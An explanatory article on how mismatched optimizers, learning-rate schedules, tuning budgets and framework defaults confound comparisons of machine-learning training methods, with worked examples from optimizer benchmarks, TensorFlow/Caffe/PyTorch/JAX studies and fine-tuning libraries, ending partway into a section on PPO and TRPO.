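# Confounded baselines: how mismatched optimizers, learning-rate schedules and tuning distort comparisons of machine-learning training methods

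## How a training comparison works and how its baseline can mislead

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training is the automatic search for parameter values that make the function useful, for example for recognizing what a photograph shows or predicting the next word of a text. Training a large network takes a lot of computation, and researchers keep proposing methods intended to shorten training or produce a better network. The evidence for such a method is nearly always a comparison. Researchers train a network with the new method, train the same network with an existing method, called the baseline, and report which result was better.

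Two such runs rarely differ only in the method. Each also has hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training starts, and values that suit one method may suit another badly. A confound is a difference between the runs, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. If the new method had well-chosen settings and the baseline had poor ones, the reported gain may come from the settings. This can happen without bad faith. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that the people who propose a method also control the baseline, and can easily pick settings that work well with the new method without knowing how well those settings suit the old one.

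### The training loop and two update rules

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Changing every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient entry therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset would take too long, so the program draws a small random sample, called a batch, computes the loss and gradient on it, and updates the parameters. This is one step, and a run may repeat it hundreds of thousands of times, with a new batch each time. Researchers then evaluate the network on validation data, which they kept out of training.

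The starting values of the parameters and the order of the batches are random, and a number called the seed determines them. Changing the seed can shift a result by as much as the gaps that papers report. When Dahl and colleagues retrained an image classifier with 20 different seeds and changed nothing else, its validation error ranged from 22.4 to 23.0 percent.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small factor, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Most people who use SGD add momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients that keeps the parameters moving in directions on which successive batches agree. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, give the rule in a form equivalent to this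 one, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate and $\gamma$ for the momentum setting:

$$v_t = \gamma\, v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, v_t$$

If the gradient $g$ stays the same for many steps, $v$ grows to $g/(1-\gamma)$. With the common choice $\gamma = 0.9$, that is ten times the gradient, so SGD with momentum eventually takes steps about ten times as large as plain SGD at the same learning rate. A comparison that uses one learning rate for both therefore gives them quite different step sizes.

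AdamW, long the dominant optimizer for language models, goes further and rescales every parameter's step separately. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, write it essentially as follows (they also cap the size of the gradient first):

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t} + \epsilon} - \eta_t\, \lambda\, \theta_t$$

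Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $s$ a running average of its square, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how far back the averages reach. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on, so the update uses the corrected values $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat s_t = s_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero.

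Because AdamW divides the gradient by its own typical size, the size largely cancels. At the first step, the result of this division is almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$. If a parameter's gradient entry is 0.002 and the learning rate is 0.1, SGD's first step moves the parameter by 0.0002, while AdamW's moves it by 0.1, which is 500 times as far. The learning rate therefore measures different things in the two optimizers. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a tuning guide for practitioners, warns that the ranges of learning rate that work well for Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and for a variant of momentum typically differ by several orders of magnitude.

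The strength of the decay term is the product $\eta_t\lambda$, so it depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.008 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best values that Wen and colleagues found for AdamW on their smallest model, each step shrinks the parameters by 0.08 percent. Halving the learning rate also halves this shrinkage, so an experimenter may weaken the decay without realizing it.

### The learning-rate schedule

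Hardly anyone keeps the learning rate fixed through a whole run. The usual plan raises it from near zero over the first steps (the warmup) and lowers it later (the decay). Leaving the warmup aside, these are the common shapes for a run of $T$ steps with peak rate $\eta_{\max}$:

| Schedule | Learning rate at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Constant | $\eta_{\max}$ throughout |
| Step | $\eta_{\max}$ up to a chosen step, then a lower value, such as a tenth of it |
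| Linear | $\eta_{\max}(1 - t/T)$ |
| Cosine | $\eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\right)$ |
| Warmup-stable-decay | $\eta_{\max}$ for most of the run, then a fall over the last stretch |

The online tutorial *Learning Rate Scheduling* illustrates the effect of decay by training a small image classifier with Adam for 100,000 steps, at a base rate chosen by an earlier search, and changing only the schedule between runs. With a constant rate, the model kept improving, but its training loss ended higher than with the linear schedule. Most of the decaying schedules reached about the same lower loss, including one that held the rate steady for three quarters of the run and then cut it to a tenth. Cutting the rate after one quarter lowered the loss immediately but slowed learning from then on. The tutorial suggests that a high rate drives progress but leaves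 the parameters jittering around a good position, and that lowering the rate lets them settle. The experiment used one small network and a single run per schedule, but this explanation fits how people use these schedules at scale.

The loss in the middle of a run therefore understates what the run has achieved. Linear and cosine schedules also depend on $T$, so the planned end of the run affects every step before it. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, notes that extending a cosine run changes which schedule would have been better from the start, and that a halfway checkpoint reflects a learning rate chosen with later decay in mind.

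Dahl and colleagues showed how easily this can produce a false speedup. They tuned AdamW on the image classifier mentioned above for two run lengths, 186,666 and 233,333 steps, with a cosine schedule stretched to fit each. The search picked the same hyperparameters both times. Over 20 seeds, the median errors were 22.7 percent for the short run and 22.6 percent for the long one, a difference barely distinguishable from the variation between seeds. The short run took a fifth fewer steps, so a paper that labeled it "new method" and the long run "baseline" could have reported a speedup of 1.25 in steps, even though both runs used AdamW.

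### The best learning rate depends on method and task together

No single learning rate suits every method on a task, because the same number means a different step size under each update rule. A good learning rate also depends on the task. In an experiment on small photographs, Dahl and colleagues compared AdamW with Nesterov momentum, a close relative of the momentum rule above, and gave each its best learning rate from a sweep. Nesterov had the lower test error, 3.8 percent against 4.1. They then changed one detail of the network, the spacing at which its last block samples the image. Nesterov's error jumped to 7.3 percent, while AdamW's hardly changed. The altered network had a much more sharply curved loss at the start of training, and high learning rates now made Nesterov unstable. Adding 1,000 steps of warmup brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8 percent, again lower than AdamW's. Without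 the warmup, it would have been natural to conclude that AdamW suits the altered network better.

A method's best settings also vary from task to task. Dahl and colleagues drew 100 hyperparameter settings for each of four optimizers and tried them on eight tasks, including speech recognition and translation. Every setting did at least 16.9 percent worse on at least one task than the best setting for that task, and for two of the optimizers the gap was at least 23 percent.

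Even near-identical methods can need different learning rates on the same task. Cautious AdamW is AdamW modified to skip an update wherever its direction disagrees with the current gradient. On a language model of 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues got Cautious AdamW's best loss, 3.100, at a learning rate of 0.008. Plain AdamW did best at 0.004, with a loss of 3.110. When they raised AdamW's rate to 0.008 and left its other settings at their best values, training failed and the loss ended at 7.837. A comparison that used 0.008 for both could therefore have shown a gap of 4.737 instead of 0.010.

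### Three comparisons that answer different questions

Suppose that methods A and B are each used to train an image classifier at three learning rates. Each score is the percentage of images that the classifier labels correctly.

| Learning rate (invented example) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80 | 73 |
| 0.003 | 77 | 78 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 80 |

Methods A and B both peak at 80, but A wins by 7 points if a laboratory fixes the learning rate at 0.001, and B wins by 11 if it fixes the rate at 0.01. In either case, the laboratory can truthfully report that it trained both methods under identical conditions.

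Now suppose that A's released code has a default learning rate of 0.003 and B's has a default of 0.01. With these defaults, A scores 77 and B scores 80. This comparison is useful to someone who plans to run both programs unchanged, but it doesn't show whether B's 3-point lead comes from its method or its default learning rate.

A critic who notices the different learning rates may rerun the comparison with identical settings for everything except the training method. At a rate of 0.003, B's lead falls to one point, and at 0.001, A wins clearly. Each matched rerun measures how the methods differ at that particular rate, which removes the original confound. However, the shared rate is closer to one method's best rate than to the other's, and this new confound is easy to miss because the settings are described as identical.

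In a tuned re-run, each method gets its own best settings, found with comparable effort. Here the result is 80 for both. This comparison is relevant to which method is better for someone willing to tune, and a paper's title usually implies this kind of comparison.

Matched re-runs are still useful in some cases, and the terms in Google's guide help identify them. The "scientific" hyperparameter is the one under study. "Nuisance" hyperparameters must be tuned separately for each value of it to make the comparison fair. "Fixed" hyperparameters stay the same throughout, so the conclusion may not hold at other values. The more strongly a setting interacts with the thing under study, the more harm fixing it does. Two pieces of software that carry out the same update rule should have the same best learning rate, so fixing it does little harm, and a gap that remains at identical settings points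 to a difference in the software. Two different optimizers may not share a best learning rate, and the guide advises assuming that the learning rate, momentum and schedule need separate tuning.

Even when a comparison is re-run with both optimizers tuned, it is hard to make the tuning comparable. Choi and colleagues object to searching the same range of values for both optimizers because this assumes that similarly named settings should take similar values, which is often false. They suggest that the choice of search range may be the single most important factor behind the optimizer rankings in the literature at the time. Dahl and colleagues tested a version of this by tuning AdamW twice, once over a narrow range of learning rates and weight decays and once over a much broader range that contained the narrow one. With 20 trials each, the broad search ended at 24.3 percent error on their image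 classifier and the narrow one at 23.3 percent. The broad search could not have done worse with unlimited trials, but it wasted too many of its 20 on poor values.

One way to check whether a method has been tuned enough is to compare it with a special case of itself. If the more general method loses, the most likely explanation is an incomplete search of its settings. Momentum with $\gamma = 0$ is plain SGD, so properly tuned momentum can never do worse than SGD. Adam can in turn imitate momentum if $\epsilon$ is very large and the learning rate is increased to match. Choi and colleagues found that neither momentum nor Adam did worse than the method it generalizes once they tuned every setting, including $\epsilon$, although earlier studies had reported Adam losing to momentum.

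A tuned re-run also doesn't show how much work the tuning took. Xu therefore separates the best result under a comparable search budget from "default robustness", the size of the region of settings in which a method does nearly as well as its best. If two methods have equally good best results, the one that is less sensitive to poorly chosen settings may well be the better choice in practice.

### From a loss gap to a speedup

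Papers on training methods often report a speedup instead of a difference in loss. Xu gives the definition:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{resource the baseline needs to reach the target}}{\text{resource the new method needs to reach the target}}$$

A speedup can be measured in steps, data, arithmetic operations or seconds, and its size depends on which is used. For language models, data usually means tokens, the words and word fragments into which a program splits text. A method that needs 20 percent fewer tokens has a speedup of 1.25 in tokens. If each of its steps takes 5 percent longer, the speedup in time is only about 1.19. The speedup also depends on the target loss. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) calls for any claim of a speedup to state the target loss and the stretch of training it covers, because an early lead may vanish by the end.

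The numerator has to be estimated if the baseline never reached the new method's loss. Wen and colleagues train AdamW on several amounts of data $D$, fit a curve of the form $L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$ to the final losses, and use it to estimate how much data AdamW would have needed. For the model with 520 million parameters, AdamW's losses were 3.110, 3.023, 2.958 and 2.913 at 10, 21, 42 and 85 billion tokens. Successive doublings of the data lowered the loss by 0.087, 0.065 and 0.045. Muon, a newer optimizer, reached 2.900 at 85 billion tokens, which is 0.013, or less than half a percent, below AdamW's loss. But the curve is so flat by then that AdamW would need a little under 110 billion tokens to match Muon, based on a fit to those four losses. The token speedup is therefore about 1.3.

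At 10 billion tokens, where the curve is steeper, the same gap of 0.013 would have meant a speedup of only about 1.1. Muon's actual lead there was 0.037, which again gives a speedup of about 1.3. As training lengthened, the gap in loss shrank by almost two thirds while the speedup stayed much the same. Both measures are correct, but a reader who sees only the loss gap will get a very different impression from one who sees only the speedup.

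When the loss curve is flat, a small error in the baseline's loss likewise becomes a large error in the measured speedup. Wen and colleagues treat a configuration as approximately optimal if its loss is within 0.0064 of the best they found. At 85 billion tokens, a baseline that misses its best loss by that much makes a rival look roughly 1.12 times as fast, even if the rival is no better than the well-tuned baseline. A reported 10 percent saving on long runs is therefore reliable only if the baseline was tuned to within a few thousandths of its best loss, and baselines in optimizer papers have often missed by far more.

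The measure breaks down near the fitted curve's floor, $\beta$, which is about 2.79 for AdamW in this example. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), which calls the ratio a token multiplier, notes that the number of tokens the baseline needs grows without limit as the target approaches that floor. A very large speedup at the end of a long run may therefore depend mostly on the fitted value of $\beta$.

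The choice of reference curve matters too. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) converts losses into equivalent computation in two ways. The first measures each optimizer against its own curve at a smaller batch size. This shows how much its performance drops when the batch grows, but it cannot rank the optimizers because each has a different reference curve. To rank them, the paper measures all of them against a single optimizer's curve.

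*Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) avoids extrapolation by taking the worse of the two final losses as its target, which both runs reach, and finding the point at which the better run first reaches it. The paper does this only for cosine schedules, because under warmup-stable-decay much of the fall in loss comes in the last stretch, so the crossing point is not very informative. Even with a cosine schedule, this method probably understates the gain, because the better run crosses the target before its learning rate has finished falling, while the baseline has had its full decay.

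## TensorFlow, Caffe, PyTorch and fine-tuning libraries compared under different defaults

A training framework is software for building and training neural networks. It provides ready-made layers, computes gradients and applies the optimizer's updates. Two frameworks that do the same calculation should produce equally good networks, apart from random variation and rounding, so the choice between them should affect only speed, memory use and convenience. But early comparisons reported large differences in accuracy.

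### Default settings in TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch

A group at Georgia Tech published two of these comparisons. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Frameworks*, compared frameworks under their default networks and settings. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Measurement Study of Deep Learning as a Service Framework*, then measured how changing those defaults affected TensorFlow, Caffe, Torch (the predecessor of PyTorch) and Theano.

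In this work, a framework's "default" is whatever its example program uses. The instructions for TensorFlow's default setting on the group's web page, git-disl's *Benchmarking on MNIST*, are to run one example script. Torch had no default training length, so Wu and colleagues tried several and kept the best.

They used two collections of small images, MNIST (grayscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs of ten kinds of object). An epoch is one pass through the training images. The times and accuracies below come from the same machine, with one graphics processor (GPU).

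| Dataset and framework | Optimizer | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Training time (s) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TensorFlow | Adam | 0.0001 | 50 | 18.2 | 69 | 99.21 |
| MNIST, Caffe | SGD | 0.01 | 64 | 10.7 | 97 | 99.14 |
| MNIST, Torch | SGD | 0.05 | 10 | 12 | 338 | 99.22 |
| CIFAR-10, TensorFlow | SGD | 0.1 | 128 | 2,560 | 12,477 | 87.00 |
| CIFAR-10, Caffe | SGD | 0.001, then 0.0001 | 100 | 10 | 164 | 75.52 |
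| CIFAR-10, Torch | SGD | 0.001 | 1 | 45 | 1,907 | 65.96 |

On MNIST the accuracies are too close to rank the frameworks. TensorFlow and Torch differ by 0.01 percentage points, or one of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, TensorFlow leads Caffe by 11 points and Torch by 21, but the lead may not come from the framework itself. TensorFlow's example made 256 times as many passes through the data as Caffe's, with a learning rate at least 100 times as high. The example networks for CIFAR-10 also differ considerably.

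Wu and colleagues tested one of these differences by training Caffe for as many epochs as TensorFlow. On CIFAR-10, training for 2,560 epochs raised Caffe's accuracy from 75.52 to 77.34 percent, closing less than a sixth of the gap to TensorFlow. The improvement wasn't steady, since a run of 2,000 epochs ended at 75.48 percent. When they cut TensorFlow's training to 256 epochs, its accuracy fell only from 87.00 to 86.40 percent. Training length therefore explains little of the 11-point gap. The learning rate, batch size and network remain possible causes, and these experiments don't separate their effects from the framework's.

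The training times are just as misleading. Caffe finished training on CIFAR-10 in 164 seconds, while TensorFlow took almost three and a half hours, 76 times as long. Per epoch, however, TensorFlow took 4.9 seconds and Caffe 16.4, so TensorFlow processed the images more than three times as fast. The per-epoch times don't isolate the frameworks' speed either, because the networks and batch sizes differ.

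The MNIST experiments show that a learning rate borrowed from another framework can fail badly. When Wu and colleagues raised Caffe's rate from 0.01 to Theano's default of 0.1 and left its batch size at 64, training failed completely. With a batch size of 6,400, Caffe reached 99.18 percent accuracy at the same rate. At a rate of 0.4, Torch scored 36.43 percent with its default batch size of 10 and 99.24 percent with a batch size of 100, using the same network and number of epochs.

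Defaults also transferred poorly between datasets. A batch size of 1 gave Torch its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its worst on MNIST, where 10 worked best.

Wu and colleagues changed batch size, training length and learning rate together, which moved TensorFlow ahead of Torch on MNIST. Accuracies were 99.45 percent for TensorFlow, 99.32 for Torch and 99.18 for Caffe. TensorFlow and Torch still weren't tuned with comparable effort, because TensorFlow's best run took over two hours and Torch's took 35 minutes.

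### Two formulas for momentum

Copying every setting from one framework to another would seem to solve the problem, but the same name can stand for different calculations. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, which describes an industry benchmark for the speed of training systems, give SGD with momentum as an example. Caffe puts the learning rate inside the running sum:

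$$u_t = \gamma\, u_{t-1} + \eta_t\, g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - u_t$$

PyTorch and TensorFlow leave the learning rate out of the sum and multiply by it afterwards, as in the momentum formula given earlier.

Substituting each running sum into itself repeatedly, starting from zero, gives the size of the step that each form takes:

$$\text{Caffe: } \sum_{k=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-k}\, \eta_k\, g_k \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } \eta_t \sum_{k=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-k}\, g_k$$

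Caffe's form multiplies each past gradient by the learning rate in effect when that gradient was computed, while PyTorch's form multiplies all of them by the current learning rate. If the rate is constant, it can be factored out of the first sum, and the two forms are identical. They differ when a schedule changes the rate.

Suppose that momentum is 0.9, the gradient stays at 1 and the learning rate has been 0.1 for a long time. Caffe's running sum has settled at $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, so its step is 1. PyTorch's sum has settled at 10, and multiplying by 0.1 also gives a step of 1. Now the schedule cuts the learning rate to 0.01. The next steps are:

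$$\text{Caffe: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.91 \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } 0.01 \times (0.9 \times 10 + 1) = 0.10$$

PyTorch's step immediately shrinks tenfold, while Caffe's shrinks by 9 percent at first. Caffe's step is still 0.41 after ten steps and takes 43 steps to come within 10 percent of its new value. Over the whole transition, Caffe's form moves the parameter an extra 8.1 units, a distance that would take PyTorch's form 81 steps at the new rate.

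During warmup the lag has the opposite effect. If the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the next step is 0.19 in Caffe's form and 1 in PyTorch's, so the warmup in Caffe's form is gentler than scheduled. Multiplying Caffe's stored sum by the ratio of the new rate to the old one at each change reproduces PyTorch's behavior.

Real gradients vary, so the effect is less regular than in this example. Mattson and colleagues say the difference is tiny in many cases but can keep large-batch training from converging. This may be because large-batch runs use high learning rates and fewer steps, so a lag of a few dozen steps takes up more of the run.

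### Aligning ResNet-18 in PyTorch and TensorFlow

Networks with the same name can differ too. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* (2018) reports that popular frameworks came with subtly different versions of ResNet, a family of image classifiers long used as a standard test. One version used a different order of operations inside its blocks. Another replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that lets a small part of them through. One framework offered both a quickstart example and a high-performance version. The quickstart did not follow the recommended practices for speed, so using it in a comparison would have made the framework look slow.

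Moreau, Massias and colleagues (2022), in *Benchopt*, went through this alignment systematically. Benchopt is a software library for running optimization benchmarks, and one of its examples trains ResNet-18, the smallest standard ResNet, in both PyTorch and TensorFlow. Using small automated tests to check whether the two versions behaved alike, Moreau and colleagues found these differences in the ready-made components:

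| Component | PyTorch | TensorFlow with Keras |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay in SGD | Added to the gradient | Applied directly to the parameters |
| Strength of decoupled weight decay | Coefficient times learning rate | Coefficient alone |
| Share of the old average that batch normalization keeps | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Starting weights of convolution layers | Normal distribution, scaled by the number of outputs | Uniform distribution, scaled by the average of inputs and outputs |
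| Starting weights of the last layer | Uniform, scaled by the number of inputs | Uniform, scaled by the average of inputs and outputs |
| Starting bias of the last layer | Random | Zero |
| Bias in convolution layers | No | Yes |
| Position of the first sample when a layer skips every other pixel | Shifted at the start | Shifted at the end |
| Variance estimate that batch normalization uses after training | Unbiased | Biased |

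Weight decay is the easiest of these to get badly wrong. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the parameters directly instead of adding a term to the gradient. Moreau and colleagues trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.02. PyTorch multiplies the two, so each step shrinks the parameters by 0.002 percent. With the same settings in TensorFlow, each step would shrink them by 2 percent, a thousand times as much. Without gradients to counteract it, that decay would remove 87 percent of a parameter's value in 100 steps. TensorFlow's decay also stays constant when the learning rate falls, unless the user schedules it separately. Moreau and colleagues therefore multiplied TensorFlow's coefficient by the learning rate.

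For SGD, PyTorch adds the weight decay term to the gradient, so the term is included in the momentum sum. TensorFlow's optimizer doesn't offer this option, and the other kind of decay gives significantly different results. Moreau and colleagues therefore had to add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which matches PyTorch's decay once its coefficient is adjusted by a factor of two.

Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both for use after training, when there may be no batch. PyTorch and TensorFlow both call the setting for these averages "momentum", but in TensorFlow it is the weight on the old average, and in PyTorch it is the weight on the new batch. Copying a value of 0.9 from TensorFlow to PyTorch would therefore give the latest batch 90% of the weight instead of 10%. By default,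 PyTorch's average covers about the last 10 batches and TensorFlow's about the last 100.

The bias in TensorFlow's convolution layers has no effect, because batch normalization subtracts the mean afterwards. The pixel shift probably has no effect on final accuracy either, but Moreau and colleagues removed it because it made the two networks harder to test against each other. They couldn't reconcile the variance estimates. The unbiased estimate is larger than the biased one by a factor of $m/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of values used. The gap is 14 percent with 8 values and 0.1 percent with 1,000, so it matters mainly for small batches and in deep layers, where few values remain.

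Training settings had a large effect within one framework. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from about 18 percent to about 8. Adding weight decay, momentum and a cosine learning-rate schedule lowered it to 4.45 percent, compared with the previous best published figure of 4.73 for this network on the website Papers with Code. Moreau and colleagues say that baselines regularly omit these familiar techniques. A comparison of frameworks could therefore show a gap of several percentage points only because one side cropped its images and the other did not.

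### Throughput and final quality

Throughput is the amount of data that a program processes per second. It depends on the framework, the hardware, the network and the batch size, but hardly on the learning rate, because multiplying by 0.001 takes as long as multiplying by 0.01. Wu and colleagues' measurements confirm this. They trained TensorFlow's MNIST network three times at a batch size of 5,000, changing only the learning rate:

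| Learning rate | Training time (s) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8,484 | 99.37 |
| 0.001 | 8,380 | 99.45 |
| 0.01 | 8,332 | 98.59 |

The times are within 2 percent of each other, but the error rate is more than two and a half times as high at the largest learning rate as at the middle one. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore ruin a comparison of accuracy while leaving a comparison of throughput valid. A framework's developers can fairly claim credit for higher throughput on the same network and batch size. A claim of better accuracy needs much stronger evidence, because accuracy depends mostly on settings that a user could carry over to another framework.

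Implementations are easier to align when a study measures only speed. They must use the same network and batch size, which determine the arithmetic in each step, but differences in the learning-rate schedule have little effect on the comparison. *TBD* (Zhu, Akrout and colleagues, 2018) compared training on TensorFlow, MXNet and CNTK, using eight models from six application areas, including translation and speech recognition. It examined how efficiently the hardware ran, and Mattson and colleagues class it as a throughput benchmark.

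Throughput is also a limited measure because a faster implementation may train a worse network. Mattson and colleagues note that the accuracy lost by computing with less precise numbers may not show until late in training. A larger batch can also raise throughput but require more passes through the data. In MLPerf's first round, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs to reach the target accuracy at a batch size of about 4,000, and more than 80 at about 16,000. Measuring the time to a fixed accuracy catches both problems, but the result then depends on the learning rate and schedule again.

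### torchtune, axolotl and Unsloth

Fine-tuning libraries are used to train an existing language model further on a smaller dataset. They are newer than the frameworks they are built on, such as PyTorch, and each has its own example configurations. Weights & Biases' *Trainer performance comparison* (2024) compares three of them, torchtune, axolotl and Unsloth, using tests from June 2024.

The author started from torchtune's configuration for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and matched the other two libraries to it as closely as possible. All three used the same dataset of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and all three trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, about 20 million here. The two settings that determine the size and strength of the LoRA addition were also the same.

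On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, Unsloth was 23.4 percent faster than torchtune and used 17.7 percent less memory. On the older RTX 3090, it was 27.1 percent faster and used 16.9 percent less. Axolotl was about 3 percent slower than torchtune in a single run. The meaning of "faster" is ambiguous. A 23.4 percent higher speed saves 19 percent of the time, but the author also mentions a 25 percent time saving, which would require a speed a third higher.

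The torchtune runs in the comparison with Unsloth used an option that compiles the model into faster GPU code before training. On the 4090, this option raised torchtune's throughput by 15.3 percent and shortened the whole run by 11.7 percent. The time saving was smaller than the throughput gain alone would give because compiling takes time at the start. Without the option, Unsloth's lead would have been considerably larger. Axolotl has a similar option, which the author didn't test, so its 3 percent deficit is weak evidence of how fast it can run.

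The author reports catching "a number of errors" in the original results, without listing them, and warns that others may remain. One known remaining difference is how the libraries packed the data, that is, how they joined short examples into longer sequences so that less of each batch was empty. As a result, the libraries needed different numbers of steps to process the same data. Times per step are therefore not comparable, and a warmup of a given number of steps covers a different share of the data in each library. The author edited torchtune's text template so that the examples had the same format, but couldn't align some of the figures the libraries reported.

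The write-up mentions a memory-saving version of AdamW but doesn't describe the learning-rate schedules, and it doesn't report any difference between the libraries in optimizer or schedule. It therefore gives no basis for blaming the speed gaps on mismatched schedules, which are an unlikely cause anyway because the learning rate has little effect on training time. A mismatch could still affect the quality of the fine-tuned models, but the author compared only speed and memory. The results support choosing Unsloth to save time on a single GPU, at least with the mid-2024 versions, but they don't show which library produces the best model.

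### JAX and PyTorch with the same hyperparameters

The most recent evidence comes from AlgoPerf, Dahl and colleagues' benchmark, which scores training algorithms by how quickly they reach set targets on a range of tasks. It ranks submissions in PyTorch together with those in JAX, Google's other framework. This is fair only if the two versions of each task compute the same function and the same gradients. They should also take about the same time per step.

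*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results from September 2026 that help separate the effect of the framework from that of the hyperparameters. Two submissions used Muon, and the PyTorch version scored 0.423 out of 1 while the JAX version scored 0.285. Starting from the JAX version, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one factor at a time. Moving it to PyTorch with the same hyperparameters added 0.012. Dividing Muon's matrix calculations among the GPUs, instead of repeating them on each, added 0.017. Switching to the PyTorch submission's hyperparameters added 0.109, almost four fifths of the gap. The hyperparameters clearly mattered most, although the exact shares depend on the order of the changes, since going back to the repeated calculations at the end lowered the score by 0.040.

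Kasimbeg and colleagues timed training with Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the parameters over the run instead of relying on learning-rate decay. The versions in the two frameworks had the same core hyperparameters and, on six tasks, the same batch sizes. The ratios below compare their average step times. A value above 1 means PyTorch was slower.

| Task | PyTorch step time divided by JAX's, version 1 | Version 2 |
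|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Image classification, vision transformer | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Translation | 1.12 | 1.07 |

Neither JAX nor PyTorch is faster overall. On three of the tasks the gap is below 20 percent, but a version 2 training step on ResNet-50 takes 2.4 times as long in PyTorch, and one on DeepSpeech takes more than five times as long in JAX. The DeepSpeech gap exists partly because Kasimbeg and colleagues had switched off a faster JAX routine after a bug made it compute wrong gradients. They are still investigating the gaps on the two image tasks.

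These differences can alter a ranking of optimizers. In PyTorch, version 2 of Schedule-Free AdamW came first of 13 submissions, with a score of 0.568. In JAX it came fifth, with 0.441, and reached the targets on a different set of tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to the differences in running time. Their explanation is plausible for DeepSpeech, because the PyTorch version needed 76 percent of the allowed time and the JAX version, whose steps took five times as long, would have run out of time.

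Running time alone does not explain the gap on the image tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues also scored the submissions against easier targets, which for these tasks allowed an error of about 25 percent instead of just under 23. On the vision transformer, the JAX version reached the easier target after 27 percent of the allowed time. With steps 1.7 times as long, the PyTorch version should have reached it after about 46 percent, but it never did. On ResNet-50, the JAX version needed 11 percent, which implies about 26 percent for PyTorch, but the PyTorch version never reached the target there either. None of the six PyTorch submissions reached the easier target on either image task, while six of the seven JAX submissions did on each. Some other difference must be making the PyTorch results worse. It could be a setting outside the core hyperparameters, or a mismatch between the two versions of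 the tasks like the ones Moreau and colleagues found in ResNet-18.

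## PPO and TRPO with and without the same implementation details

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that bring it more numerical reward. Two of the most popular reinforcement learning algorithms are TRPO and its refinement, PPO. PPO earned higher rewards, and many researchers credited its central idea. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the gain to additions in PPO's code that the TRPO baselines lacked. These additions are deliberate changes to how training works, unlike most differences between software frameworks.

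### How TRPO and PPO limit each update

PPO and TRPO both train a policy, a network that gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent acts for a while under its current policy and records what happens. The algorithm then estimates the advantage $\hat A$ of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that situation. A second network, the value network, estimates that average by predicting future reward. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

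The recorded actions come from the old policy $\pi$, so they are a reliable guide only while the new policy stays close to it. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) makes this closeness an explicit constraint:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\rho\,\hat A\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Enforcing the limit $\delta$ takes a lot of computation, even with the approximations that TRPO uses in practice. PPO (proximal policy optimization) drops the constraint and clips the objective instead:

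$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability beyond 20 percent above its old value does not increase the objective further.

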